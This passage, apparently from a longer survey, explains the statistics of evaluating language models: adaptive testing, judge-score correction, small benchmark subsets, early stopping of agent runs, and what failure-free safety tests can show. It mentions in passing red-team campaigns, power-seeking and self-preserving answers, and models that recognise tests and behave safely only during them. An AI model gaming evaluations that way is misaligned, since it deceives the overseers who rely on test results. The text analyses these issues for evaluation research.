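The standard error of θ is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information. An item with a = 2 has an information of 1 if the model has a 50% chance of passing it, but only 0.08 if the chance is 98%. About 13 items that easy provide as much information as one item the model has a 50% chance of passing.

Suppose every item in a benchmark has a = 2, the difficulties are spread evenly from −3 to 3, and a new model's ability is 0, so it would pass half the items. The standard error of its raw score on 16 random items is 12.5 points. Estimating θ from the same 16 results reduces the error to about 7.2 points, because knowing the difficulties lets the evaluator correct for an easy or hard draw. If the 16 items are instead chosen to have difficulties near 0, the error falls to about 4.2 points. A real adaptive test would do slightly worse because its first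 few items would not be well matched to the model.

These gains depend on the formula being right and on each item being as hard for the new model as for earlier ones. They also require a model's results on different items to be unrelated once its ability is accounted for, which fails if several items test the same narrow skill. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EarlyEval*, credit the adaptive method Fluid Language Model Benchmarking with improving efficiency and reducing variance. An adaptive test that also stops when the result looks clear needs one of the valid stopping rules from the previous section.

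### Correcting cheap scores with trusted ones

*Prediction-powered inference* doesn't require results from earlier models. Like the method for combining cheap and human scores in the previous section, it takes the average of many cheap scores, perhaps from a language model acting as a judge, and corrects it using trusted scores for a few randomly chosen items:

estimate = average cheap score on unchecked items + average of (trusted − cheap) on checked items

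Suppose a judge model rates 90% of 2,000 responses as safe. Of another 100 responses, the judge rates 91 as safe and human experts rate 85. The judge's rate on those 100 is 6 points too high, so the corrected estimate for the large set is 90 − 6 = 84%. If the judge and the experts disagree on eight of the 100, the standard error is about 2.8 points, compared with 3.6 for the experts' ratings alone. To get the same precision without the judge, the experts would have to rate about 158 responses.

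A poor judge can make the estimate worse. If the judge and the experts disagreed on 20 of the 100 responses, with the same six-point difference on average, the standard error would be 4.5 points. Later versions of the method avoid this by giving less weight to the judge's scores when they predict the experts' scores poorly.

*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) applies the same idea to the choice of items. Here the scores to be corrected are predictions of how the new model will do on each item, based on how earlier models did. The method, called augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW), runs the new model on a random set of items, fits the predictor to those results, and corrects the average prediction for the whole benchmark by the average error on the items run. If the predictions have a correlation of 0.7 with the actual results,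 the variance of the estimate falls by up to about half (0.7²), which is like having twice as many items. If the predictor gives every item the same value, the estimate is the average of the random sample.

### How reliably do small sets rank models?

Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, tested whether small sets rank models in the same order as full benchmarks. They ran 50 trials on each of four benchmarks, using published results of up to 470 models. In each trial, they treated up to 300 randomly chosen models as earlier models and the rest as new. They also split the items in half and drew the small sets from one half. They compared Anchor Points, tinyBenchmarks and two other selection methods with two kinds of random sampling.

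Their measure is the *minimum detectable ability difference*, or MDAD. For each pair of new models, they checked whether the same model scored higher on the small set as on the full set. They grouped the pairs by the difference in full-set accuracy, in steps of half a point. The MDAD is the smallest difference at which the two rankings agree at least 80% of the time.

| Benchmark | Items | Models | Smallest difference that any method ranked reliably with 10 items |
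|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 10,631 | 366 | 3 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 470 | 3.5 points |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 5,761 | 470 | 6 points |
| GPQA | 448 | 470 | 6.5 points |

With ten items, Anchor Points did best. On MMLU, tinyBenchmarks had an MDAD of 12.5 points and random sampling had one of 20. For two models that differed by two points on MMLU-Pro, no method ranked the better one higher more than 65% of the time. Ties probably explain part of random sampling's poor result, because the MDAD formula does not count a tie as agreement. Two equally good models that disagree on 30% of items would tie on ten random items almost a quarter of the time.

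The advantage of choosing items disappeared as the sets grew. With about 250 items (200 for GPQA), random sampling was competitive with the selection methods, and all of them had an MDAD of two points or less. On BIG-Bench Hard, the MDAD of tinyBenchmarks fell from 16 points with 10 items to 4 with 100 and 1 with 1,000. With 1,000 items, Anchor Points did worst, probably because its groups had become very uneven in size. On MMLU-Pro, 47% of the groups contained a single item, and the largest tenth of groups contained half the benchmark.

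An 80% chance of ranking two models correctly is also a much weaker standard than 80% statistical power. For a random sample, correct ranking at that rate requires a true difference of about 0.84 standard errors, while 80% power at the 5% significance level requires 2.80. If 250 random items have an MDAD of two points, the usual test would reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points.

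Developers often compare models of the same size, whose scores tend to be close. Yauney and colleagues examined 32 models with 8 billion parameters, most of which scored between 27% and 40% on MMLU-Pro. With 25 items, every method had an MDAD of at least five points, and 51% of the pairs differed by five points or less, so the small sets were unlikely to preserve their order. Even with 1,000 items, most methods could not reliably rank the 21% of pairs that differed by two points or less. Small sets are better at identifying the top model, because it is usually further ahead of the others. With 25 items, the difference in scores exceeded the MDAD in two thirds of the top model's comparisons, but in only a third of those for a model in the middle of the ranking.

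A selection method might also have overfitted to the items it chose from. To check, Yauney and colleagues compared the chosen sets' rankings with those on the unused half of each benchmark. When they chose items from a benchmark as a whole, the MDAD hardly changed, so the sets predicted rankings on new items of the same kind about as well as on the original items. The predictions were modestly worse when they chose a separate set for each subject.

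### Do new models fail on the same items as old ones?

Random splits, like the one in this experiment, make the earlier and new models similar on average. Zhang and colleagues first tested 11 methods under this favourable condition, on 19 benchmarks with at least 84 models each. They treated three quarters of the models as earlier ones and predicted the others' full scores from their results on 50 items. They measured the average error of these predictions and repeated each experiment 100 times.

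A simple method did better than most of the elaborate ones. It drew 50 items at random and predicted a model's full score from its results on them, using a regression fitted to earlier models' results. This reduced the average error by 37% compared with using the average score on a random sample as the estimate, while the refined version of tinyBenchmarks reduced it by 30%. Trying 10,000 random sets and keeping the one that predicted best raised the reduction only to 42%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that learning to predict the full score matters much more than choosing the items.

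Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, agree that regression helps but find that good selection does too. Their method adds one item at a time, favouring items that are informative about the full score and overlap little with those already chosen. Their regression also allows for pairs of items, since passing both may indicate more than the sum of the two. With 30 or 50 earlier models, this gave smaller errors than the other methods, including the search through 10,000 random sets, but it performed poorly with very few earlier models. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) similarly found that its method, BestRand, did best when only a few earlier models were available, while methods that learn from earlier results improved as the number grew.

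Zhang and colleagues then used weaker models as the earlier ones and the best models as the new ones, as happens when a developer releases a model better than its predecessors. Most methods no longer beat the plain average of a random sample. On ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, regression on a random set more than halved the error when the earlier models covered the full range of accuracy. When all the earlier models were below 80% accuracy, regression still helped for new models below 80%, but its predictions got much worse for models above that.

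This can happen when a method uses only pass/fail records. Suppose every earlier model failed the same 200 of a benchmark's 1,000 items. Those items have identical records, which don't show which of them a stronger model will pass. If Anchor Points keeps one item to represent all 200, that item adds either 0 or 20 percentage points to the stronger model's score, even if the model would pass 60% of the 200 and should get 12 points. A random sample of 50 items from the benchmark would contain about ten of the 200 and give a rough estimate of how many the model can pass.

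Across benchmarks, the methods that beat random sampling did so mainly for new models whose results resembled those of earlier models. The error of the plain average did not depend on this similarity. AIPW was the only method that consistently beat the plain average for stronger models too, because it corrects the predictions using the new model's own results. Its advantage was modest, and it shrank as the gap between the new models and the earlier ones grew. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2025) also reports that the assumption that new models will agree with earlier ones does not generalize well, and proposes tailoring the set of items to each new model.

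### Predicting benchmarks that nobody ran

Developers now often report dozens of benchmark scores for a new model. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, tried to predict most of these scores from a few. They collected 2,604 public scores of 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which covered only 23% of the possible model-benchmark pairs, and used their method, BenchPress, to predict the missing scores.

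It first converts percentage scores to log-odds and puts all benchmarks on a common scale. It then gives each model and each benchmark an offset for its general level and two further numbers, u₁ and u₂ for the model and v₁ and v₂ for the benchmark. The prediction is

overall average + model offset + benchmark offset + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂.

The method finds the u and v values by fixing one set, solving for the other, and alternating until the predictions fit the known scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tried different numbers of these pairs and found that two gave the best predictions. In the completed scores, they found one main pattern that reflects general capability and another that separates kinds of task, such as coding and competition mathematics.

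The most realistic test used 27 models, with each model's scores predicted only from models released before it. The median error was 9.20 points with one known score for the new model, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten. But the calculation counts the known scores as predictions with zero error, which lowers the median, especially with ten. For a model with 31 scores, the average in the collection, and ten of them known, the median of all 31 errors is only the sixth smallest of the 21 actual prediction errors. Part of the fall from 4.83 to 2.57 therefore comes from counting the known scores.

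For a model with 50% accuracy, a random sample of about 50 items from the unrun benchmark would give a median error of 4.8 points, and a sample of about 13 would give 9.2. Predicting the score from five other benchmarks is therefore roughly as accurate as running 50 items from the benchmark itself. Prediction can save a lot of money if each item is a long agent task, but very little if the items are short questions. A random sample has the advantage that the likely size of its error is known, even for an unusual model.

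Zeng and Papailiopoulos also searched for the five benchmarks that best predict the rest and got a median error of 3.93 points. They warn against expecting this accuracy elsewhere, because they chose the five using the same scores they then predicted. In a separate test that hid half of each model's scores, the predictions ranked the better model higher in 92% of pairs whose scores differed by at least five points, and in 84% of all pairs without a tie. Predictions were more accurate for models with a close peer in the collection and when the earlier models were recent. Zeng and Papailiopoulos do not consider the predictable benchmarks unnecessary, partly because even a correct prediction lacks the results on individual items that show where a model fails.

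### Stopping agent runs early

Shi and colleagues keep every task but stop an agent's run once its outcome seems clear. An agent that keeps making the same edit and getting the same error will probably fail, while one that has made the right fix may take many more steps to test it. Their method, EarlyEval, trains two classifiers on other agents' completed runs, one to predict success and one to predict failure. The classifiers use signs such as the number of edits, repeated actions, error messages and, where available, overlap with a reference solution. If either classifier's estimated probability reaches a threshold after any step, EarlyEval stops the run and records the predicted outcome as the result.

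Shi and colleagues tested this on more than 21,000 runs, always leaving out the agent being evaluated when training the classifiers. On TerminalBench's command-line tasks, they also left out every agent that shared its model or, in a separate test, its scaffold. The table lists the thresholds they recommend.

| Benchmark | Threshold | Steps saved | Average change in an agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
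| SWE-bench Verified | 0.95 | 26.0% | 1.1 points |
| TerminalBench, new model | 0.90 | 25.4% | 2.1 points |
| TerminalBench, new scaffold | 0.85 | 17.7% | 2.0 points |
| Toolathlon (tool use) | 0.90 | 23.0% | 0.9 points |

Stopping early does not reduce sampling error by itself, because the number of tasks stays the same. But an evaluator could use the saved steps to run more tasks. Saving 26% of steps leaves room for about 35% more tasks of similar length, which would reduce the standard error of a 50% score from 5.0 points with 100 tasks to 4.3 with 135. For a small evaluation, that reduction may justify an error of about one point from the predictions. The prediction error doesn't shrink as the number of tasks grows, so with thousands of tasks it would outweigh the reduction in sampling error.

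The classifiers were less reliable on unfamiliar scaffolds. On TerminalBench, only 69% of the runs that EarlyEval stopped as successes at a threshold of 0.85 would have succeeded. Predictions of failure were more accurate, at 92%. Shi and colleagues therefore stopped only runs that seemed likely to fail when they ranked the agents on TerminalBench and Toolathlon. The rankings stayed close to the originals, but this method can only lower scores, and in the test with new models, one of the top three agents on TerminalBench lost 4.6 points. Shi and colleagues recommend EarlyEval for repeated tests during development and full runs for published scores.

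### When there are no earlier results

A new benchmark has no earlier results that evaluators could use to group items, estimate their difficulty or train classifiers. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that EarlyEval cannot work on such a benchmark. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) considers new models that have no results on a benchmark, but its predictions rely on the model's results on other tasks and on other models' results on that benchmark. If no model has run the benchmark, the latter don't exist. Scales++, however, chooses items by the cognitive demands they make and needs no earlier results, according to Zeng and Papailiopoulos. Evaluators can also divide the items by topic and draw randomly from each, which prevents an accidental shortage of one topic without assuming anything about how models behave.

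Past results on safety evaluations can be uninformative even when many models have taken them. If earlier models refused nearly every harmful request, their results hardly differ between requests and reveal little about which ones a new model might answer. A new training method can also change which requests a model handles badly without making it more or less capable, so a single scale of ability may not rank models correctly. In Zeng and Papailiopoulos's analysis, a benchmark called Safety was among the five least related to general capability, although the relationship was still positive.

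Early stopping is particularly risky in tests of dangerous abilities. A classifier trained on weaker agents may predict failure from repeated errors and stop a stronger agent that would have recovered, so the evaluator would miss the success the test was meant to find. Prediction-powered inference is less affected by a lack of earlier results, because it needs only an automated grader and a random set of responses for people to check. It can correct for a grader that misses harmful responses from a new model, provided the checked set contains enough of them to reveal the problem.

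## What does a clean result show when the failure is rare?

Some safety evaluations test for behaviour that a model should never show, such as helping someone build a weapon, and find none. Such a *clean result* is good news, but a model that fails on one prompt in 10,000 would still have a 95% chance of passing a 500-prompt test. The usual standard error doesn't capture this uncertainty, because it is zero when no failures are observed.

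### The rule of three

If a model fails on a share p of the item population, it passes a random prompt with probability 1 − p and n independent prompts with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a failure rate of 1%, the probability of a clean result is 37% with 100 prompts and 0.7% with 500. The highest failure rate that a clean result leaves open, at 95% confidence, is the one at which this probability is 5%:

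(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Any higher rate would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. (This is the Clopper-Pearson limit with the whole 5% allowance on one side.) There is also a shortcut. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out this *rule of three* in a medical journal in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting no deaths or complications in a series of more than 30 patients. The next table compares the rule with the exact limit.

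| Prompts, all clean | Exact limit | Rule of three | Failures in a million uses at the exact limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% | 259,000 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% | 95,000 |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% | 29,500 |
| 520 | 0.574% | 0.577% | 5,740 |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 0.1% | 998 |

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. At 95% confidence, a clean result on it is consistent with a failure rate as high as 0.57%, or about one in 174. At that rate, a million similar requests would produce about 5,700 harmful responses. Lowering the upper limit to one failure in a million would require about three million prompts without a failure.

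The true failure rate may be far below the limit, so the limit is not a forecast. Any estimate of how far below depends almost entirely on the prior, because the data contain no failures. After 520 clean prompts, Laplace's rule predicts about 1,900 failures in the next million uses. A prior worth half an imaginary pass and half an imaginary failure predicts about 960, and a prior with no imaginary counts predicts zero. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) treats such disagreement between supposedly neutral priors as a reason to put real knowledge about the event into the prior.

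The same article warns that upper limits meant to be cautious can backfire when someone uses them in later calculations. For example, a developer might see no failures of one kind in 50 tests and 10 failures of another kind in 520 tests. The upper limits on the two failure rates are 5.8% and 3.2%. If the developer ranked problems by these limits, it would first address the one that never occurred in its tests.

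### Failure-free testing of software

Engineers who build safety-critical software faced this problem long before language models existed. A common requirement for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked whether testing could ever show that a program meets such a requirement.

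They assume that failures occur at random at a constant rate, and they start from a prior that expresses ignorance about the rate. If a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

The probability of running for another t hours without failure is one half when t equals t₀, the number of failure-free hours already observed. A thousand hours without failure therefore gives even odds of another thousand. Even odds of a billion hours without failure would require a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years.

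If a model has produced no failures on n prompts, and we assume a uniform prior over its failure rate, the probability that it produces none on the next N prompts is (n + 1)/(n + N + 1). After 520 prompts without a failure, that probability is about 50% for the next 520 prompts and 0.05% for the next million.

A strong prior can make up for a short test, but then the conclusion comes from the prior. With the simplest prior of the kind Littlewood and Strigini use, an engineer who expects a median time to failure of b hours before the test will expect b + t₀ hours after t₀ hours of testing without a failure. An engineer who tests for a thousand hours without a failure and concludes that the median is a million hours must have started with a median of 999,000.

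Littlewood and Strigini looked for other evidence that could justify such a strong belief and found that it was also weak. For example, if a development method has succeeded in all ten projects that used it, the rule of succession gives a probability of only 92% that it will succeed in the next one.

Finding and fixing failures brings diminishing returns, because common faults tend to appear first. In one command-and-control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to rule this out by testing is to run the program for a long time afterwards. A developer who retrains a model after it fails a safety test has the same difficulty, because the prompts the old version passed are weaker evidence about the new one.

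### Choosing between two failure rates

The rule of three limits the failure rate of one model. An evaluator might instead want to know whether a model's failure rate is at some unacceptable level or only half as high. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a single-author preprint, calculates how far a clean result should shift belief between the two. The measure is the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the result at the higher rate divided by its probability at the lower rate:

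likelihood ratio = [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ ≈ exp(−np/2)

To compare two possible failure rates after a clean result, an evaluator can divide the probability of that result at the higher rate by its probability at the lower rate. Multiplying the odds of the higher rate before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it. With 520 clean prompts and candidate rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77, so an evaluator who thought the two rates equally likely would lower the probability of the higher one from 50% to only 44%. With candidate rates of 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.07, and the probability falls from 50% to 7%.

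Kaur also calculates how many prompts a test needs so that a model with a given failure rate has less than a 5% chance of a clean result. The test needs 299 prompts for a failure rate of 1% and 2,995 for a rate of 0.1%. AdvBench is therefore large enough to catch a model that fails on 1% of such prompts, but a model that fails on 0.1% would still have a clean result 59% of the time.

Kaur uses these figures to argue against dismissing safety benchmarks altogether. They can give strong evidence about fairly common failures, but no practical number of prompts is enough for very rare ones. Even with 100,000 prompts, a clean result can't halve the odds that the higher rate is the true one if that rate is below about one in 72,000.

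These calculations are correct, but Kaur's claim that a clean result can be stronger evidence than an observed failure is easy to misread. It compares a test with no failures to a test of the same size with exactly one. If the candidate rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, a failure is twice as likely at the higher rate, so it doubles the odds of that rate. In a test of 520 prompts, the 519 clean ones multiply those odds by 0.77. The combined ratio is 2 × 0.77 = 1.54, which is somewhat stronger evidence against the model than a clean result would be in its favour.

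The two results are equally strong when the higher candidate rate is

p = ln 2 / n,

or 0.13% for 520 prompts. Above this rate, the clean result is the stronger evidence. At 0.27%, one failure in 520 leaves the odds unchanged. Beyond that it favours the lower candidate rate, since a model that failed on 1% of prompts would be expected to fail about five times. Kaur notes this reversal, yet still describes a clean result at 1% as carrying 1.4 times the evidence of one observed failure, even though both results would then count in the model's favour.

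The comparison also applies only to questions about rates. One verified example is enough to show that a model can produce a certain dangerous output, but a clean result on prompts that rarely elicit that output provides almost no evidence that it can't.

### Detecting a halved harm rate

Developers often claim that a new model is safer than its predecessor. To check this, an evaluator has to compare two small failure rates, which takes more prompts than setting an upper limit on one. Kaur simulated tests the size of eight published evaluation suites and found that their power to detect a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% ranged from 14.9% to 59.3%. The table shows four of the suites and the failure rates that a clean result on each would not rule out.

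| Suite | Items | Highest failure rate left open by a clean result | Chance of a clean result at a true rate of 0.1% | Power to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 1.19% | 78% | 14.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 0.75% | 67% | 18.7% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.57% | 59% | 22.6% |
| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | 2,100 | 0.14% | 12% | 59.3% |

These figures depend only on the number of items and the assumed failure rates, so they do not rank the suites by quality. XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless requests that a model should not refuse, and SafetyBench contains only multiple-choice questions about safety.

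The number of prompts needed follows from the formula for comparing two accuracies. When failures are rare, the variance per item of the difference between two separate tests is about p + p/2 = 1.5p, and the difference itself is p/2. Kaur uses a one-sided test at the 5% level, which replaces the 2.80 standard errors of the usual two-sided test with 2.49. For 80% power this gives

n ≈ 2.49² × 1.5p / (p/2)² ≈ 37/p

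prompts per model. That is about 3,700 at a failure rate of 1%, close to Kaur's figure of 3,679, and about 37,000 at 0.1%. At 8%, a frequency that some kinds of harm have reached, fewer than 500 are enough.

Kaur's calculation assumes that the two models answered separate sets of prompts. Evaluators normally give both models the same prompts, which can greatly reduce the number needed. In the best case, the new model fails only on prompts that the old one also failed. An exact one-sided test then needs at least five prompts that only the old model failed, and a test of about 1,340 prompts would produce that many 80% of the time. In practice, the new model will usually also fail some prompts that the old one passed, so the number needed is higher.

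### Attack campaigns count as single trials

Many safety tests involve *red teaming*, in which people or programs attack a model and adjust each attempt according to the last response. An expert who sends 100 prompts this way has not run 100 independent trials, because each prompt depends on what happened before and they all share the expert's skill and ideas. Kaur therefore counts the whole campaign as one trial. A second trial would mean starting over with a different attacker or random seed.

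One campaign can still be worth more than thousands of fixed prompts. Let q₁ be the probability that a campaign succeeds against an unsafe model and q₀ the probability that it succeeds against an acceptable one. If the campaign fails, the likelihood ratio is

(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀).

With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1, this is 0.11. Getting the same ratio from fixed prompts would take about 4,400 clean ones if the candidate failure rates were 0.1% and 0.05%. But if q₀ were 0.85, the ratio would be 0.67, because a campaign that nearly always succeeds against acceptable models too tells the evaluator little when it fails. The proportion of attacks that succeed is thus a poor measure of how informative a red team's failure would be. (Kaur's commentary on these examples speaks of a difference of two orders of magnitude. By the preprint's own formula, the difference in evidence per campaign is about fivefold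 on a logarithmic scale.)

To estimate q₁, the evaluator has to run the campaign on a model known to have the dangerous capability, a check called a *positive control*. Without it, nobody can tell whether a clean result means the model lacks the capability or the attackers failed to bring it out. According to Kaur, AI developers often build suitable models but almost never report how often their tests succeed on these models.

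The positive control can also suffer from a small sample. If a campaign succeeds in all five attempts against the control model, the same reasoning that gives the 95% limit for clean results gives a lower limit on q₁ of only 0.05^(1/5), or 55%. Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires a model known to be acceptable.

A clean result would be even less informative if the model recognised tests and behaved well during them. Kaur argues that if the model adopts one strategy for the whole test, the number of prompts stops mattering beyond a certain point. For instance, if an unsafe model has a 20% chance of recognising the test and behaving safely throughout, the likelihood ratio can't fall below 0.2, even after a million clean prompts. Estimating q₁ from a control model that doesn't change its behaviour during tests would give too high a value.

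Evaluators also need to say whether they are counting prompts or responses. For Claude 2 in 2023, Anthropic reported four harmful cases among 328 prompts, which by Kaur's calculation gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 responses, and did not report what share of them were harmful, which is the rate that matters most to users. When prompts are related, a clean result is more likely at any given failure rate, so it is consistent with a wider range of rates.

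### Forecasting failures from near misses

All of these methods record only whether a prompt led to a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) also measures each prompt's *elicitation probability*, which is the probability that it produces a given behaviour in a single sampled output. A prompt with an elicitation probability of 1% will usually look safe in a test that samples it once, but it will produce the behaviour about once in every hundred attempts.

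A model in public use receives far more prompts than any test contains, so some of them will probably have higher elicitation probabilities than the worst one in the test. Jones and colleagues forecast how much higher. Their method converts each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

It then takes the ten highest scores among the m test prompts and pairs each with the share of prompts that score at least as high, which is 1/m for the highest score, 2/m for the next and 10/m for the tenth. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that the logarithm of this share often falls along a straight line as the score rises:

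ln(share) = aψ + b

The method fits a and b by least squares and extends the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of prompts expected in use. It then converts the score ψ at that point back to a probability, p = exp(−exp(−ψ)), which is the forecast of the highest elicitation probability among n prompts.

Suppose that among 1,000 test prompts the highest elicitation probability is 1 in 100, the tenth-highest is 1 in 10,000, and the eight between them lie on the line connecting the two. As the share of prompts falls from 10/1,000 to 1/1,000, −ln p halves, which is the same as taking the square root of the probability. Each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts halves −ln p again. The forecast is therefore 10% for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 32% for the worst of 100,000, although sampling each of the original 1,000 prompts once would probably have produced few or no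 failures.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They had a model generate up to 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions, used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts, and compared the forecasts with the measured values. In most of these experiments, they calculated the probability of one specific harmful answer directly from the model, which takes much less computation than sampling thousands of responses. The baseline fits a normal distribution to all the scores, while their method fits a line to the ten highest.

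They also forecast the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, and the *aggregate risk*, which is the probability that at least one of n prompts produces the behaviour when each is sampled once. Aggregate risk can be high even if no single prompt is dangerous. With 100,000 prompts that each have an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, it is 63%.

| Forecast | Average error, straight line | Average error, baseline |
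|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The errors are in powers of ten, so an average of 1.7 corresponds to a factor of about 50. For the highest elicitation probability, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured value. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, or a factor of about 3,000. The straight-line method is therefore usually fairly close but sometimes very far off, and its forecasts have no error bars to show which are far off.

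A forecast that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high, because it makes the model look safer than it is. The straight-line method underestimated the highest elicitation probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. Using 1,000 test prompts instead of 100 reduced the straight-line method's average error from 2.15 to 1.29 powers of ten when it forecast the worst of 10,000 prompts.

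Jones and colleagues caution that the forecasts are sensitive to which prompts happen to be in the evaluation set, because the line is fitted to only the ten highest scores. In the example of 1,000 prompts, if the evaluator had not drawn the worst prompt, fitting the line to the next ten would have lowered the forecast for 100,000 prompts from 32% to about 15%.

The straight line may also not continue. If a trigger phrase appears in one prompt in 50,000 and makes the model fail every time, a test of 1,000 prompts has only a 2% chance of including it, so the phrase will usually have no effect on the ten highest scores. Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts on sets at most 1,000 times larger than the evaluation. They expect the method to extend to billions of prompts, which is hard to check.

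Results were mixed under more realistic conditions. A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled 100 to 500 responses to each prompt and checked for useful harmful content anywhere in the response. Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were off by an average of 17 percentage points, and three quarters of the time they correctly predicted whether it would exceed 50%. Repeated sampling requires generating and grading many responses, such as 100,000 for 1,000 prompts sampled 100 times each. It also can't give a usable score to a prompt that never produces the behaviour in those 100 responses.

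Another experiment varied the instructions that define a model's role and measured how often the model chose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The straight-line forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the baseline. But developers most need a forecast when no instruction in the evaluation has pushed that probability above 50%, and in those cases the errors were 14 points for the straight-line forecasts and 18 for the baseline.

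### Probabilities too small to sample

Some researchers try to estimate the probability of a rare output directly. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested methods for doing this on very small language models, with one to four layers, given random inputs. The target outputs had probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, which the researchers measured by running each model on more than four billion inputs. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times. With so few runs, ordinary sampling would nearly always find nothing, and could not distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

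One of their approaches, *importance sampling*, draws more of the inputs that are likely to cause the output and then corrects for the oversampling. If a model fails on half of all prompts containing a certain phrase, and one prompt in a million contains it, the true failure rate is one in two million. The evaluator writes a test in which half the prompts contain the phrase, so a quarter of all the test prompts lead to failures. The phrase is 500,000 times as common in the test as in the population, so each failure counts for 1/500,000. The estimate is 0.25/500,000, or one in two million, and a thousand prompts are enough to get it within about 5 or 6% of the true rate.

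This only works if the evaluator can find inputs that cause the failure. Wu and Hilton's other approach, *activation extrapolation*, needs no such inputs. It records the numbers inside the model on ordinary inputs, fits a distribution to them, and calculates how often that distribution would produce the output. One version splits each record into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, as if the two were independent. This turns 65,536 records into more than four billion artificial ones.

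Importance sampling gave the better estimates in Wu and Hilton's experiments, but they had adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to known true probabilities, partly because their error measure could not handle estimates of zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that an evaluator would not have those probabilities in practice. They devised a measure that accepts zeros and repeated the comparison on the same small models without the adjustment. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often found no triggering input and returned zero, while the recombination method tended to overestimate the probability.

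Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. A probability of one in 100 million is the product of eight steps, each with a probability of one in ten. The method starts with many artificial internal states, keeps those closest to producing the output, makes varied copies of them, and repeats until some produce it. The estimate is the product of the shares of states that survived each step. Its accuracy depends on the distribution from which the method draws the artificial states, and a poor fit in the tails of that distribution caused some large underestimates.

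Which method performed best depended on how heavily underestimates were weighted relative to overestimates. When the two were weighted about equally, Parulekar and Liu's method did best on two of the three models and roughly tied on the other. When underestimates were weighted much more heavily, the recombination method did better because most of its errors were overestimates. An evaluator worried about catastrophic failures might therefore prefer the recombination method, even though it is less accurate.

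These experiments are still far from safety evaluations of large models, because the event is always a single word or word fragment. Parulekar and Liu describe two other approaches from 2026 for whole responses. Angell and colleagues steer the model towards harmful responses, then correct for the steering to estimate how often a fixed prompt leads to a harmful response. Dorman and colleagues search the space of complete responses for rare ones. Better estimates of this kind could supply the elicitation probabilities for Jones and colleagues' forecasts.

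### When real use differs from the test

Every limit and forecast so far depends on future prompts coming from the same population as the test prompts. If they don't, a clean result by itself puts no limit on the failure rate in use. Kaur proves this with a case where the model fails only on a kind of prompt that is very rare in the test population and very common in use. For example, a model might fail on every long conversation. If long conversations make up 0.1% of the test population and 40% of real use, a test of 520 prompts has a 59% chance of a clean result, even though the model fails in 40% of real conversations.

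An evaluator can carry a limit over to real use only with an assumption about how the two populations differ. If no kind of prompt is more than w times as common in use as in the test, then

failure rate in use ≤ w × failure rate in the test.

If some kinds of prompt are up to 10 times as common in real use as in the test (w = 10), a clean result on 520 prompts puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 5.7% instead of 0.57%. If the test leaves out some kinds of prompt altogether, no value of w is large enough. If they make up 5% of real use, the failure rate could be as high as 5.5%, and adding more prompts of the original kinds could never bring the limit below 5%.

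Kaur compared the wording of AdvBench and HarmBench prompts with about 9,000 real requests from a public collection of chats. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real requests. This confirms that the benchmarks do not represent everyday use, which their designers never intended them to do. The prompts imitate attacks, and Kaur acknowledges that they may resemble real attacks much more closely. Similar wording also does not guarantee a similar failure rate.

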